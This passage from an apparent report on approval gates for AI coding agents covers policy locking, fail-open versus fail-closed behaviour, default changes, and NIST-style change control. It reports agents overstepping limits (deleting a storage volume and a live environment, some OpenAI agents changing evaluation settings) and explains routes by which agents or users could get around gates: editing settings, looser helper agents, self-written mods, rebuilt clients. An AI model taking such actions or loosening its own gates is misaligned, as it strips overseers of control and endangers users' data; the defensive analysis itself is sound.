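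The setting has the same name as its equivalent in Claude Code, which should help firms that use both. But it does much less than Codex's requirements or Claude Code's managed rules, because it only rules out the loosest mode. It doesn't determine which actions need approval, so an administrator can't use it alone to require a prompt before every deletion. However, a single switch is hard to misconfigure, and neither of the traps described above could arise with it.

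### When the software can't load the policy

A locked setting has no effect on a machine that never receives it. The program may be starting for the first time, the network may be down, or the policy may contain a mistake. In each case the program must either fail open or fail closed.

According to the June documentation, Codex first looks for a valid saved copy of the cloud policy. If it has none, it tries several times to fetch the policy, and if that fails, it continues without it. This is hard to reconcile with Codex's code. The first version, from January 2026, did continue without the policy (failing open), but OpenAI (2026) listed a change to stopping instead (failing closed) among those still to make. By April, according to a copy of the code, OpenAI had made that change. For Business and Enterprise accounts, Codex tried up to five times within 15 seconds to fetch the policy, then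 stopped loading if it had none.

Most likely, nobody had updated the documentation. Code is better evidence of what a program does, but here the code is older than the documentation. OpenAI also reworked the cloud settings in May, which could have changed the behaviour again. A firm that depends on the policy should test this by starting Codex on a newly installed machine that can't reach the policy service.

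As of 20 September 2026, Claude Code fails open by default, according to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*. If it can't fetch a firm's settings from Anthropic's servers, it uses the last copy it saved, and if it has no copy, it runs without them. Any settings the firm has placed on the machine still apply. Even when the network is working, a session may start a moment before the server's settings first arrive. An administrator can instead make Claude Code exit unless it has just fetched the settings. This is the default for firms that connect through a gateway, a server they run themselves.

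Failing closed can stop a lot of work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a firm has 200 developers and its policy server is unreachable for two hours. If Claude Code requires a fresh policy, nobody can start it, and the firm loses up to 400 hours of work with the agent. If it accepts saved copies, 197 developers work under yesterday's policy, and only the three with new laptops work without one. The second outcome is better for most firms, provided that yesterday's policy was adequate.

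A program could also accept a saved copy but refuse to start without one, which in this example would stop only the three new laptops. Codex's April code worked roughly this way, but its saved copies expired after 30 minutes, so half an hour into the outage no one covered by the policy could have started a new session. Letting saved copies last longer would avoid this, but a machine that is often offline would then run on an old policy for longer. That delay could matter if the administrator has just added a gate because of an incident.

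Failing open also lets the software run without the policy when someone deliberately blocks the connection. A firm that worries only about accidents can probably accept this risk. If it worries about deliberate misuse, it has more reason to fail closed and accept the outages, but it should also make sure that people can recover from them. Claude Code lets users sign in again even when it refuses to start, since an expired login may be the reason it couldn't fetch the policy.

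Mistakes in the policy need separate handling because retrying won't fix them. If one entry in a managed policy is invalid, Claude Code skips it with a warning and enforces the rest. This is sensible for most settings, but skipping a malformed "ask" rule removes an approval gate. If the whole file is unreadable, Claude Code applies nothing from it. For some settings, Claude Code assumes the strictest value until somebody corrects the mistake. For example, if the entry restricting logins to one organisation's accounts is invalid, nobody can log in. Anthropic deliberately chose the opposite for the minimum-version setting, so that a bad policy update can't stop everyone from working.

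According to *Managed settings (organization policy)* by Snowflake, a data storage company, in a copy from August 2026, an invalid policy file puts the company's command-line agent into a restricted mode with a banner that announces the error. Users can continue some of their work, and the banner gives them a reason to tell the administrator. For a gate, this compromise seems better than ignoring the error or refusing to start. But if the file is missing, the agent runs with the user's own defaults, so an installation that fails to deliver the file does more harm than one that garbles it.

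### Where a lock is enforced

Codex's cloud requirements, Claude Code's console settings and GitHub's lock all come from a remote server, but the server only supplies the policy. Enforcement depends on the program reading and applying that policy on the user's own machine, which the user controls.

Codex signs its saved copy of the policy so that it can detect changes, and the signing key is part of the program. In its February note on this feature, OpenAI (2026) described the purpose as preventing "unsophisticated tampering". The feature was not designed to stop determined circumvention, because Codex's code is public and anyone can build a version without the checks. Anthropic similarly calls its server-delivered settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and warns that users of unmanaged devices can bypass them without administrator rights.

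These locks are still worth having. Most people who loosen a gate are in a hurry or tired of prompts, and very few will build their own version of a coding agent to avoid the gate. An employee who works around a locked setting must do so deliberately and can't plausibly call it an accident afterwards. The lock can also restrain the agent, if the software prevents the agent from editing the settings.

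The operating system can strengthen the lock. Users without administrator rights can't change a policy stored in a system folder or in the part of the Windows registry that holds machine-wide settings. Anthropic recommends storing the policy there for firms that already manage their employees' devices. Claude Code can also read a policy from a part of the registry that users can edit, but it ranks that source last and never merges it with the others.

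This protection is weaker on many developers' machines, because developers often have administrator rights so that they can install software. Those rights also let them edit the policy. Device management software can restore the original policy on a schedule, which limits how long a change lasts but doesn't prevent it. Protecting the policy also doesn't restrict other programs that could do the same work. Anthropic points out that its managed settings apply only to Claude Code, so a developer who reaches the same model through another tool isn't subject to them.

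A policy may not reach every version of the same product. Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop application, runs on Claude Code but doesn't fetch the settings from the web console. It normally reads the policy stored on the user's machine, but when it runs on Anthropic's servers, it has no such policy to read. Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud can't read a file on the user's machine, so they need the settings from the console. A firm that uses all of these has to deliver its settings in more than one way, and it needs to know which source Claude Code uses when both are present.

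A remote service gives the strongest lock when it controls the resource as well as the policy. If a database server requires an administrator's confirmation for every deletion, that requirement still holds when someone modifies the agent on a laptop or a policy fails to load. A gate at the resource has the same advantage in deciding which actions to stop.

Central delivery also creates a risk, because whoever controls the console can change settings on every developer's machine. Some of these settings make Claude Code run commands, so Anthropic requires the developer to approve them in an interactive session. If the developer refuses, Claude Code exits. In automated runs, where nobody is present to approve them, Claude Code applies the settings for that run without approval.

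Where to put a lock depends on whom it has to stop. A lock in the agent's own settings is enough to keep a tired employee from turning off the approval prompts, but stopping an insider who wants to destroy the customer database requires a lock on the database itself.

### Gates that no mode switches off

Some gates stay on whatever permission mode the user chooses. Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all prompts, intended for isolated machines, and a user who enters it has in effect loosened every ordinary gate at once. In September 2026, Anthropic nevertheless listed six kinds of action that no mode approved automatically:

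- actions that match an explicit "ask" rule
- connections to outside services that the organisation has set to "ask"
- tools that need an answer from the user in order to work
- deletion of critical directories, such as the user's home directory
- certain messages between the user's separate sessions
- reading files outside the working folder, if somebody has turned on a setting that blocks this.

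"Deny" rules also apply in every mode, and block the action without a prompt.

The list provides less minimum protection than it appears to. The entries for "ask" rules, outside services and reading files apply only if someone has set them up. On a fresh install, the only destructive actions on the list are deletions of critical directories. This gate recognises the two standard commands for deleting files and directories, and Anthropic warns that it can miss some commands. It would not have protected PocketOS, whose agent deleted the volume through a web request.

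Once Claude Code has recognised such a deletion, no allow rule can approve it. An administrator or user can loosen an ordinary gate in advance, but this kind of deletion goes ahead only if someone reviews the command each time. The decision rule from earlier favours this gate because the mistake could be as serious as erasing a home directory, while the prompt appears perhaps once in months of work.

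Anthropic later made this prompt optional in the mode that skips most prompts. Its documentation of 24 November 2026 describes a switch, available from version 2.1.311, that lets these deletions run without asking. There is a reasonable case for using it in a temporary container that the firm will throw away in an hour, where deletions cause almost no unrecoverable loss and an unanswered prompt only holds up the work. Anthropic tells users to set the switch only in an isolated environment whose contents they are willing to lose.

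A user has to set the switch before starting Claude Code, and the program ignores it in settings files, so a downloaded project can't turn it on. The switch has no effect in other modes. The prompt stays on if there is any "ask" or "deny" rule for shell commands or for reading or editing files, even one unrelated to deletion. Claude Code also keeps the prompt if it can't read the organisation's managed settings, because they might contain such a rule. Anthropic chose to make this one gate fail closed, which gives the user an extra prompt but doesn't stop them from working.

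Once the switch takes effect, Claude Code runs without a prompt both the dangerous deletions it recognises and any commands it can't fully interpret, which the check flags in case they contain such a deletion. An administrator who wants to keep the gate on employees' machines should disable the whole mode in managed settings, which also restores the ordinary prompts or the model reviewer's checks for everything else.

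## Who may change a default: the AI company, the organisation, the user and the agent

An administrator can lock an approval gate so that employees cannot change it, but the AI company decides what its product does when nobody has chosen a setting, as is the case for most users. Anthropic changed this default for Claude Code in 2026.

### How Anthropic changed Claude Code's default

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user before changing a file or running most commands, unless someone had configured it otherwise. Anthropic described this default as "purposefully conservative" in its launch announcement for auto mode on 24 March 2026. Auto mode was then an experimental option on the Team plan. An administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026).

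Anthropic removed these restrictions in steps. In the first week of June, it offered auto mode to customers who reach its models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, if they opted in (Anthropic, 2026). In July it dropped the opt-in requirement, as Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026) reports, and made auto mode generally available. In March, employees on the Team plan had needed an administrator's approval to use auto mode, but by November it was available on Team and Enterprise plans unless an administrator had turned it off.

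The bigger change was to the starting mode. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that from 14 August new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. It justified this mainly with the study in which the model reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. People who had never set a starting mode got a notice in the product, and their sessions began in auto mode. People who had chosen another mode kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once to switch. If a Team administrator had set a starting mode in managed settings, nothing changed.

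Auto mode was optional at first for Enterprise customers and for those using Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, to give administrators time to review the change. Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month and promised to notify Enterprise administrators beforehand, but made no such promise to firms using the API. The change came in version 2.1.283, released by mid-October. Anthropic says auto mode has been the built-in default since that version for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, on every plan and provider. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most of its Claude apps too, again promising to email Enterprise administrators first.

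Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, are an exception. Their sessions start in manual mode, the old default, unless somebody has chosen otherwise. This default isn't locked, because auto mode and the mode that skips most prompts remain available, and the terminal displays the keys for switching. A hospital that wants people to review the agent's actions has to disable those modes itself.

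Anthropic can also tighten the default remotely. If it turns auto mode off from its servers, new sessions start in manual mode, which would be useful if somebody found a serious flaw in the reviewer. Because a built-in default may change, a firm should write its preferred mode into managed settings even when the product already starts in that mode.

The rollout was fairly careful towards users who had already made a choice. Anthropic asked them, but merely informed everyone else. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) argues that this second group is the one to worry about, because a default also applies to people who have never thought about the question. Vonk had switched to auto mode in June, knowing what it did and accepting the blame if it went wrong.

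A decent reply is that people who never open their settings would probably also have approved a request without reading it, and the evidence suggests that the model protects most of them better. The week's notice is harder to defend for the Team plan. A customer database matters as much to a small firm as to a large one, and the small firm's administrator had only that week to read the evidence and decide.

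### Application developers

A developer who builds an agent on another company's model starts with the defaults that company has trained into it for when to ask for approval. OpenAI used to train its models to follow a single confirmation policy when operating a computer through the screen. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, instead follows OpenAI's policy for high-risk actions and a second policy that the developer supplies in a message to the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

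OpenAI can revise its part of the policy quickly if it finds a problem. Developers can also adapt the policy to their product. The developer of an AI travel agent can have the model ask before every booking, and the developer of a website-testing tool can let the model submit forms with invented data. OpenAI noted that users could in principle set their own policy too, such as a stricter one, but it didn't offer that at launch.

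Both policies are instructions to a model, so neither is an approval gate. OpenAI's guidance to developers is clear about this. OpenAI tells them to check permissions in their own software before each action, because "The model's request to act is not user permission." The guidance has three levels:

- The user must take over for the last step of a password change, or to get past a browser's security warning.
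- The agent must ask immediately before deleting data, sending a message, confirming a payment, installing newly downloaded software or changing who has access to an account.
- Permission in the user's original request is enough for logging in, uploading files or moving them, if that request was explicit.

A developer who never builds these checks has only the model's training to rely on. Building them has also become harder. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short programs that operate the computer, instead of returning one click at a time. A single program can fill in a form, submit it and delete the draft, so approving the program approves all three actions. OpenAI therefore advises developers to enforce permissions inside the functions the program calls. Its sample code uses a cruder check, which asks the user before running each program. A developer who removes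 that prompt because it is tiresome still has to write the permission checks inside the functions.

Google lets developers disable some of the safety categories that trigger confirmations in its Computer Use tool. In Google's example, a developer disables the category for data changes because the agent's job is to archive old logs. But Google treats the override as a preference, so the developer's program should always be able to handle a confirmation request.

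Developers can also tighten Google's defaults. They can remove the agent's ability to click, give it a tool for handing control to the user, and have Google scan each screenshot for planted instructions. The scan is off by default, so a developer who changes nothing gets confirmation requests for payments but no scan for planted instructions that might cause a bad payment.

### Administrators and their employees

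In practice, an organisation's authority over a gate belongs to whoever holds the right role in the product. As of September 2026, Anthropic lets only an Owner or Primary Owner view or edit the managed settings in its web console. Other roles, including Admin, can do neither. This limits who can change a powerful setting, but in a small firm the Owner may be the founder, which leaves the engineer who understands the agent unable to check in the console whether deletions still need human approval.

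A change in the console reaches running copies of Claude Code within about an hour. It applies to everyone in the organisation, so an Owner can't use the console to loosen a rule only for the team that works in disposable containers.

GitLab delegates more. The Owner of a top-level group sets rules for all its projects, and a project's Maintainers or Owners can set their own rules for that project. According to GitLab, a project's rule must be at least as strict as the group's. If the group requires approval for merging code, a project can forbid agents to merge but can't let them merge without approval. The people who know a sensitive project can add a gate without asking the top-level group's Owner, which seems better than leaving every decision to two roles.

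Administrators also loosen gates. Garner Health, a customer in Anthropic's August announcement, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so that it no longer had to maintain lists of allowed commands by hand. Another customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because prompts were making its engineers more likely to skip the checks altogether. Administrators can instead disable auto mode, and since version 2.1.251 this also ends it in sessions already running.

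For a time, Claude Code exited if an employee rejected the approval prompt for certain settings managed by their employer, such as ones that weaken its sandbox or send its traffic through another server. This gave employees a check on their employer, but their consent meant little because they could refuse only by giving up the tool. The check was probably most useful as a warning. If an intruder had taken over the console, an employee might have questioned a sudden request to route traffic through an unknown address.

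On 31 October 2026, Anthropic removed this prompt for people who sign in with a Team or Enterprise account and get their settings from Anthropic's servers. In the same release, Claude Code began refusing any stored copy of the settings that fails verification. Verification can show that the settings came from the right place, but not that an honest administrator wrote them. Anthropic didn't mention firms that deliver settings through their own gateway, so the prompt presumably remains for them.

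### What users loosen for themselves

Many users had removed the human gate long before Anthropic changed the default. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says 5% of users allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules with much the same effect, such as one allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips most prompts.

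The second figure counts sessions, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions may also have run in isolated containers, where Anthropic recommends using that mode. Even so, the figures weaken the idea that the person Anthropic replaced with a model was careful.

Anthropic's change loosened the gate for some users and tightened it for others. Someone who used to approve every command now sees few prompts. Someone with a rule allowing any Python program used to run those programs without review, but auto mode sets such broad rules aside, so the model now checks the programs. The change did least for the sessions with the weakest protection, because a mode that a user has chosen outranks the built-in default. People who routinely skip most prompts can therefore carry on as before.

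Products tend to make it easy for users to loosen approval defaults. In Claude Code, the user can switch to auto mode with a key combination or by choosing "Yes, and switch to auto mode" at a prompt for a shell command. The mode that skips most prompts takes more effort, because the user has to enable it when starting the program and, the first time, accept responsibility for what the agent does. In OpenAI's Codex, users can choose "Always allow" for an application when the agent asks to operate it, but they have to go to the settings to reverse that.

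One newer prompt in Claude Code makes tightening just as easy. The first time an agent in auto mode uses a file tool to read outside the project's folder, the user can answer "No, and block reads outside the working directories from now on". To undo that, the user has to remove the setting from every file that contains it and restart. This is a good pattern for gates in general, because a hasty keypress then makes the agent less convenient to use instead of removing a safeguard.

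### Keeping the agent out of its own settings

An agent that can edit its own permission rules effectively has no gate, because it can change "ask" to "allow" whenever a rule would stop it. According to OpenAI, some of its agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026.

Claude Code protects its settings files separately from other files. An "allow" rule in a settings file can't approve changes to these files in advance. In manual mode the user gets a prompt, and in auto mode the model reviewer normally decides. The protection also covers files that run commands later, such as those a shell reads when it starts, because an agent could otherwise put an action there that would bypass every gate. On 30 October, Anthropic extended the prompt to the stored copy of an organisation's managed settings.

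These protections have limits. In the mode that skips most prompts, changes to protected files go ahead. At some prompts, a user can let the agent edit its settings folder for the rest of the session, and a tired user may well do so. An option introduced in October blocks the agent's file-editing tools from changing settings files in every mode. The agent can still change files by running commands, so a firm that turns the option on should also protect its settings files through the operating system.

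An agent might loosen its approval gate without editing a settings file. The default rules require the model reviewer to block an agent that operates Claude Code's interface as if the agent were the user, starts another agent with approvals switched off, or approves its own code changes. According to Anthropic, users can't change the permission mode by asking the agent in the chat and have to use the program's controls instead.

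Files inside a project need extra suspicion because strangers may have written them and the agent can often edit them. Claude Code doesn't let a project's settings file start a session in auto mode or in the mode that skips most prompts. Classmethod reports that since July, Claude Code has also ignored instructions that a project's local settings file gives to the model reviewer. A project can still select a mode that automatically accepts file edits, including some deletions inside the project's folder.

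The change of default seems to have undermined part of this protection. According to the November documentation, when a project's file specifies auto mode, Claude Code ignores the user's choice and uses the built-in default. This was safe when that default was manual mode, but now that it is auto mode, a user who has chosen manual mode could apparently open such a project and start in auto mode. If the file specifies the loosest mode, the session starts in manual mode, which is how both cases should work. Users who rely on manual mode may want to check the status bar after opening an unfamiliar project.

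Many agents also hand parts of a task to helper agents, and a parent agent could get around its own limits by using a helper with looser permissions. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores any permission mode set in a helper's own definition. The model reviewer checks the task before the helper starts, applies the same rules to the helper's actions, and reviews the helper's work before the parent reads the report. If something looks wrong in that last review, the parent still gets the report, with a warning.

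The controls are weaker for add-ons. Claude Code can write small extensions to itself, which Anthropic calls mods. Since a release on 9 November, the mods it writes turn on without the user's approval in auto mode and in the mode that skips most prompts. The same release stopped mods' actions from triggering permission prompts, even when the user has an "ask" rule. "Deny" rules and the organisation's policy still apply, and in auto mode the model reviewer should see a mod when the agent saves it, because Claude Code protects the mods folder. But an "ask" rule no longer guarantees that a person will see every action it covers, so anyone who needs certainty would need a "deny" rule instead.

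### Authority in the models' own rules

AI companies also teach their models whom to obey. Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic sets the outer limits on the model's behaviour. Operators, the businesses and developers who build on the model, can adjust its behaviour within those limits, and users can adjust it further within what the operator allows. Claude should be warier of requests to loosen its behaviour than of requests to be more careful. If another agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it only as a report that somebody approved.

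The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec assigns each rule a level of authority. No system message, developer or user can override the rules at the top level. OpenAI can change second-level rules through system messages, developers can change third-level rules, and users can change fourth-level rules. Even an implied preference can override the guidelines at the lowest level. Text in a web page or a tool's output has no authority unless somebody with authority grants it some.

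The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution rank the parties in the same order, and both give outside text no authority to instruct the model. They differ mainly in how much they leave to the model's judgement. In the Model Spec, a reader can look up a default and see who may change it. Anthropic's constitution relies more on the model to judge, for example, whether an unusual instruction from an operator has a plausible business reason. That approach should handle unforeseen situations better, but it makes the model's behaviour harder to predict.

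Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, because its training may have left it with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The same training may have failed to instil this rule, so the gate has to be in the software and not only in the constitution.

### Who should decide

One answer is that whoever bears the loss should control the gate. In the earlier example, a prompt before deleting a storage volume saves the firm $25 on average and takes $2 of an employee's time. If the employee would personally suffer only 1% of the loss, through a bad week and some embarrassment, the prompt is worth 25 cents to them and takes $2 of effort, so it makes sense for them to switch it off. The firm would then lose a net $23 on average each time the prompt was skipped. This is a strong argument for letting the organisation lock the gate.

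But the organisation may not bear the whole loss either. When PocketOS lost its database, the car rental firms that depended on it also suffered, though they had no say in the agent's settings. A firm that wants its software finished sooner may accept risks on its customers' behalf.

A second answer is that whoever knows the context should decide. The employee may know that a volume is junk, or that the agent is running in a container due for deletion in an hour. An administrator writing one rule for the whole firm can't know that, and neither can Anthropic. But the prompts also interrupt the employee, and the June figures show what many people do when that happens. Knowing the context is a better reason to let employees answer individual prompts than to let them remove the prompts.

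The case for letting the AI company change a default is that it can see failures across all its users. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a certain mistake happens once in 100,000 sessions. An organisation that runs 5,000 sessions a year would expect to see it once in 20 years, and would reasonably conclude that it doesn't happen. An AI company with ten million sessions a year would see it about 100 times. It can then change the default for everyone, including people who would never have heard of the problem.

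But the AI company bears little of the loss and sells the agent's work. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes, and that auto mode makes its models more practical for tasks lasting hours. Customers who adopt a feature early may differ from the rest, so auto mode may not explain the whole increase. Both Anthropic and its customers benefit from the extra work. Anthropic no longer charges Pro, Max and Team users for the model's reviews, so it doesn't profit from those reviews. But it still gains from fewer prompts, and it commissioned most of the evidence that fewer prompts are safer, including underlying data that mostly only Anthropic can see.

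It is probably best to let any human party tighten a gate, but to require the consent of whoever would bear most of the loss before anyone loosens it. The AI company would choose cautious defaults and publish what it learns from failures. The organisation would lock the gates that protect its own and its customers' data, and employees would decide individual cases. By this standard, Anthropic was right to leave administrators' settings unchanged in August, but it should have given Team administrators the same chance to review the change as it gave Enterprise administrators. The table shows how authority was divided in late 2026.

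| Party | What it may tighten | What it may loosen | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Built-in defaults; Anthropic can also turn auto mode off remotely | Built-in defaults, for everyone who hasn't chosen a setting | Settings that users or administrators have pinned |
| Application developer | Any check in its own agent | Its own confirmation policy (OpenAI); some safety categories (Google) | The AI company's policy for high-risk actions, its terms, and confirmation requests that remain after an override |
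| Organisation | Any gate the product lets it lock; in GitLab, each project can also tighten its group's rules | Rules and starting modes for its employees | Only certain roles can edit the settings; employees must consent to some of them in some setups |
| User | Their own rules and starting mode | Anything that nobody above them has locked | Managed settings; a warning before the loosest mode |
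| Agent | Nothing in the settings, though it can stop and ask more often | Nothing, by design | Protected settings files, limits on project files and review of helper agents; mods are a weak point |

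## How a change to a gate is approved, recorded and undone

An administrator with the right role can loosen a locked gate in about a minute by changing "ask" to "allow" and saving. The procedure for making such changes determines whether anyone catches a bad one before the agent acts on it. In the storage example, suppose a simulation team creates hundreds of scratch volumes (disks for temporary results) and wants the agent to delete them without asking. The team's figures below are invented.

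### The request

The team should write down which actions will run without a prompt, for whom, why and until when. A reviewer needs a reason that can be checked, so a count of past prompts and refusals is more useful than a complaint that the prompts are annoying. Last quarter the team answered 1,200 prompts about scratch volumes and refused six, each time because a colleague was still using the volume. At $2 a prompt, answering them cost the firm $2,400.

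The value of the prompts can also be estimated from the six refusals. In the decision rule, a prompt is worth p × L × d, where p × d is the share of deletions that are harmful and that the reviewer stops. In the log, that share is 6 in 1,200. If each lost volume would have cost $5,000 in repeated computing, the prompts saved $30,000, and the firm should turn the request down. But if the software kept a copy of every deleted volume for 14 days, a mistake would cost perhaps $100 of somebody's time, and the same prompts would have saved only $600. The team should therefore ask for the copies and the looser rule together.

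A low refusal count can also mean that nobody read the prompts. Removing the prompts would then lose little, but the deletions might still be dangerous. The request should therefore also list the wrong deletions that people approved, which the firm can find by checking complaints and requests to restore data.

The software needs a definition of "scratch" that it can check. A label that the system attaches when it creates the volume is better than a name, as long as the agent can't add the label itself. Anyone can name a volume "scratch-2" and later keep a report on it. Even real scratch space can hold other people's work. In shared scratch directories, Anthropic's model reviewer by default blocks deletions that select files by a pattern or by age instead of naming them.

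The exception is also awkward to write. In both Claude Code and Codex, a rule that requires approval for every volume deletion overrides a rule that allows some of them. If the administrator removes the general rule to allow the exception, the customer database may lose its gate too. It's cleaner to write a small program that can delete only labelled scratch volumes and makes the copy first. The firm lets the agent run this program but not edit it, and keeps the gate on all other deletions.

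### Who reviews the request

The simulation team gains from the change, so somebody else should approve it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this separation of duties, which means dividing a task among several people so that nobody can abuse their authority without an accomplice. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal systems, which private firms may also use. One of its examples is that the people who administer access shouldn't also administer the audit records. In the storage example, the administrator who edits the rule shouldn't be able to edit the log of rule changes.

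Control CM-3 in the catalogue covers changes to a system's configuration. The organisation decides which kinds of change need control, reviews each proposal for its security effects, records the decision, and makes only the changes it has approved. An optional addition uses software to block changes until they are approved and to flag unanswered proposals. Control CM-4 adds an analysis of a change's likely effects before it is made and an optional check afterwards that the affected safeguards still work.

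NIST's CM-5 control restricts who can make a change. One of its enhancements, dual authorisation, requires two qualified people to approve and implement certain changes. Both need enough skill to judge whether the change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and both are accountable for it. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. A second person who can't read permission rules adds little protection, because the most likely error is a pattern that matches more than its author intended.

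NIST lists dual authorisation for individual commands separately. Adding a second reviewer for every scratch deletion would cost the firm another $2,400 a quarter, whereas having a second person review the rule might take an hour, once, and would protect every volume the rule could affect.

The catalogue lets each organisation decide many of the details, including which changes CM-3 covers and which ones need two people. A firm could comply fully and still leave its agents' permission rules out of the changes CM-3 covers, so the first step is to include them. The 2020 wording still stands, since NIST's summary of its August 2025 update lists no changes to CM-3 or CM-5.

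NIST has not finished adapting these controls to agents. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, it proposes separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents, but the only outline it offers there concerns predictive AI. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

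NIST's other recent guidance is more general. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they include keeping an agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable, and recording its actions in a log it can't alter. An earlier NIST post, described by the Japanese technology site @IT, warned that people who get too many approval requests grant them by reflex. It mentioned an alternative in which someone approves in advance a "flight plan" that limits the agent's actions. The scratch-volume exception is a small flight plan, so it deserves more scrutiny than any single deletion would get.

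Financial regulators have applied similar reasoning to automated trading. Some brokers let customers' trading programs send orders to an exchange through the broker's connection. These customers want speed, and every check slows an order down. Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission therefore requires the broker to keep pre-trade risk checks, such as credit limits, under its direct and exclusive control. A customer who wants a higher limit has to ask the broker for it.

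The simulation team is like the customer here, and whoever is responsible for the firm's data is like the broker. One weakness of this arrangement is that brokers also have a reason to want speed, because they earn money from their customers' trades. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the simulation team's output would have the same conflict of interest.

### The Kiro outage

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four sources, that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour outage in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. AWS would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers hadn't needed one.

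Amazon disputes much of this. It attributes the interruption to user error, a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon says it is entirely false that a second event affected AWS.

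The two accounts differ on whether the agent was to blame, but that matters less here than it might seem. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Somebody must have granted those permissions, and nobody had corrected them by December. CM-5 has an enhancement for this, a periodic review of who can change live systems. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It is unclear from both accounts whether somebody had turned that prompt off, which would call for a lock on the setting, or an engineer had answered yes to it, which would call for a better reviewer.

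Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This is a form of dual authorisation, and adding it suggests that a safeguard was missing before. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If it covers only the engineer's access, an agent working under that access could still delete an environment without a second person seeing the command.

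In March, after a series of outages, some linked to AI coding tools, Amazon's retail business tightened its procedure by requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). Fortune (2026) describes four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. Senior engineers are probably better reviewers than most, but there are few of them. If AI-assisted changes are a large share of all changes, senior engineers may soon be approving them as quickly as everyone else does.

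### Testing and releasing the change

Before loosening the gate, the simulation team can test the proposed rule on last quarter's log. Suppose the rule would have let through 950 of the 1,200 deletions, including one of the six that people refused. The team then adds a condition that no machine has used the volume for three days. The new version would have let through 900 deletions and none of the six. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team wrote the condition after seeing those six cases.

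A fairer test uses new deletions. For a month, the software records what the rule would have done while people keep answering the prompts. Suppose the rule would have allowed 300 deletions, and people refused none of them. If something hasn't happened in n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 1% here. With copies to restore from, a prompt that stops at most one $100 mistake in 100 deletions is worth at most $1, less than the $2 it costs. Without copies, it could be worth up to $50, and a month with no refusals wouldn't be nearly enough to justify removing it.

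The firm can then release the change to a few people. OpenAI lets administrators write separate requirements for a group of Codex users. As of June, Codex applied only the first matching group policy, so a trial policy that contained only the new exception would drop the group's other limits. The administrator should therefore copy the full policy and change one line. Anthropic's web console sends the same settings to everyone, but a firm that uses it could install the scratch-deletion program on only a few machines.

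Once a firm removes the approval prompts, it loses people's refusals, its best source of evidence. It can keep some of that evidence by reducing human review in stages. For example, a clinic that lets an AI prescribe acne creams could have a physician approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

The first step should depend on how many prescriptions the physician had to correct, and not just on the number of patients, which will reach 100 even if many prescriptions were wrong. With no corrections in 100 prescriptions, the true rate of errors a physician would catch could still be as high as 3%. With none in 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. A 3% rate may be tolerable for a cream that a patient can stop using, but it would be far too high for deleting customer databases. The second step should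 also depend on whether the later reviews came soon enough to fix mistakes.

A weekly sample can miss rare mistakes for a long time. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20, and one in 1,000 is harmful. A harmful prescription would appear in the sample about once a year, after roughly ten patients had received one. Complaints and reports of side effects should therefore supplement the sample, and the physicians should agree beforehand on what would bring back full approval.

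For the scratch volumes, the firm might check 20 deletions a week and restore the prompts if anyone loses data that the copies can't replace. It should also restart the trial when the agent switches to a new model, because the earlier results came from the old one.

The exception should expire after perhaps 90 days unless the team applies to renew it. By then the simulations may have ended, or someone may have started storing other data on those volumes. The administrator may need to schedule a job to remove the rule, because writing down an expiry date doesn't change the settings.

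### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

All this would be far too slow for adding a gate after an accident. In the earlier example of volumes without a backup, a prompt was worth $25 and cost $2. If the agent proposes 40 such deletions a week, the firm loses $920 on average by taking a week to approve a gate it needs, but $80 by taking a week to remove one it doesn't. Right after an accident the gap is probably wider, because the accident suggests that the agent is more dangerous than the firm had assumed.

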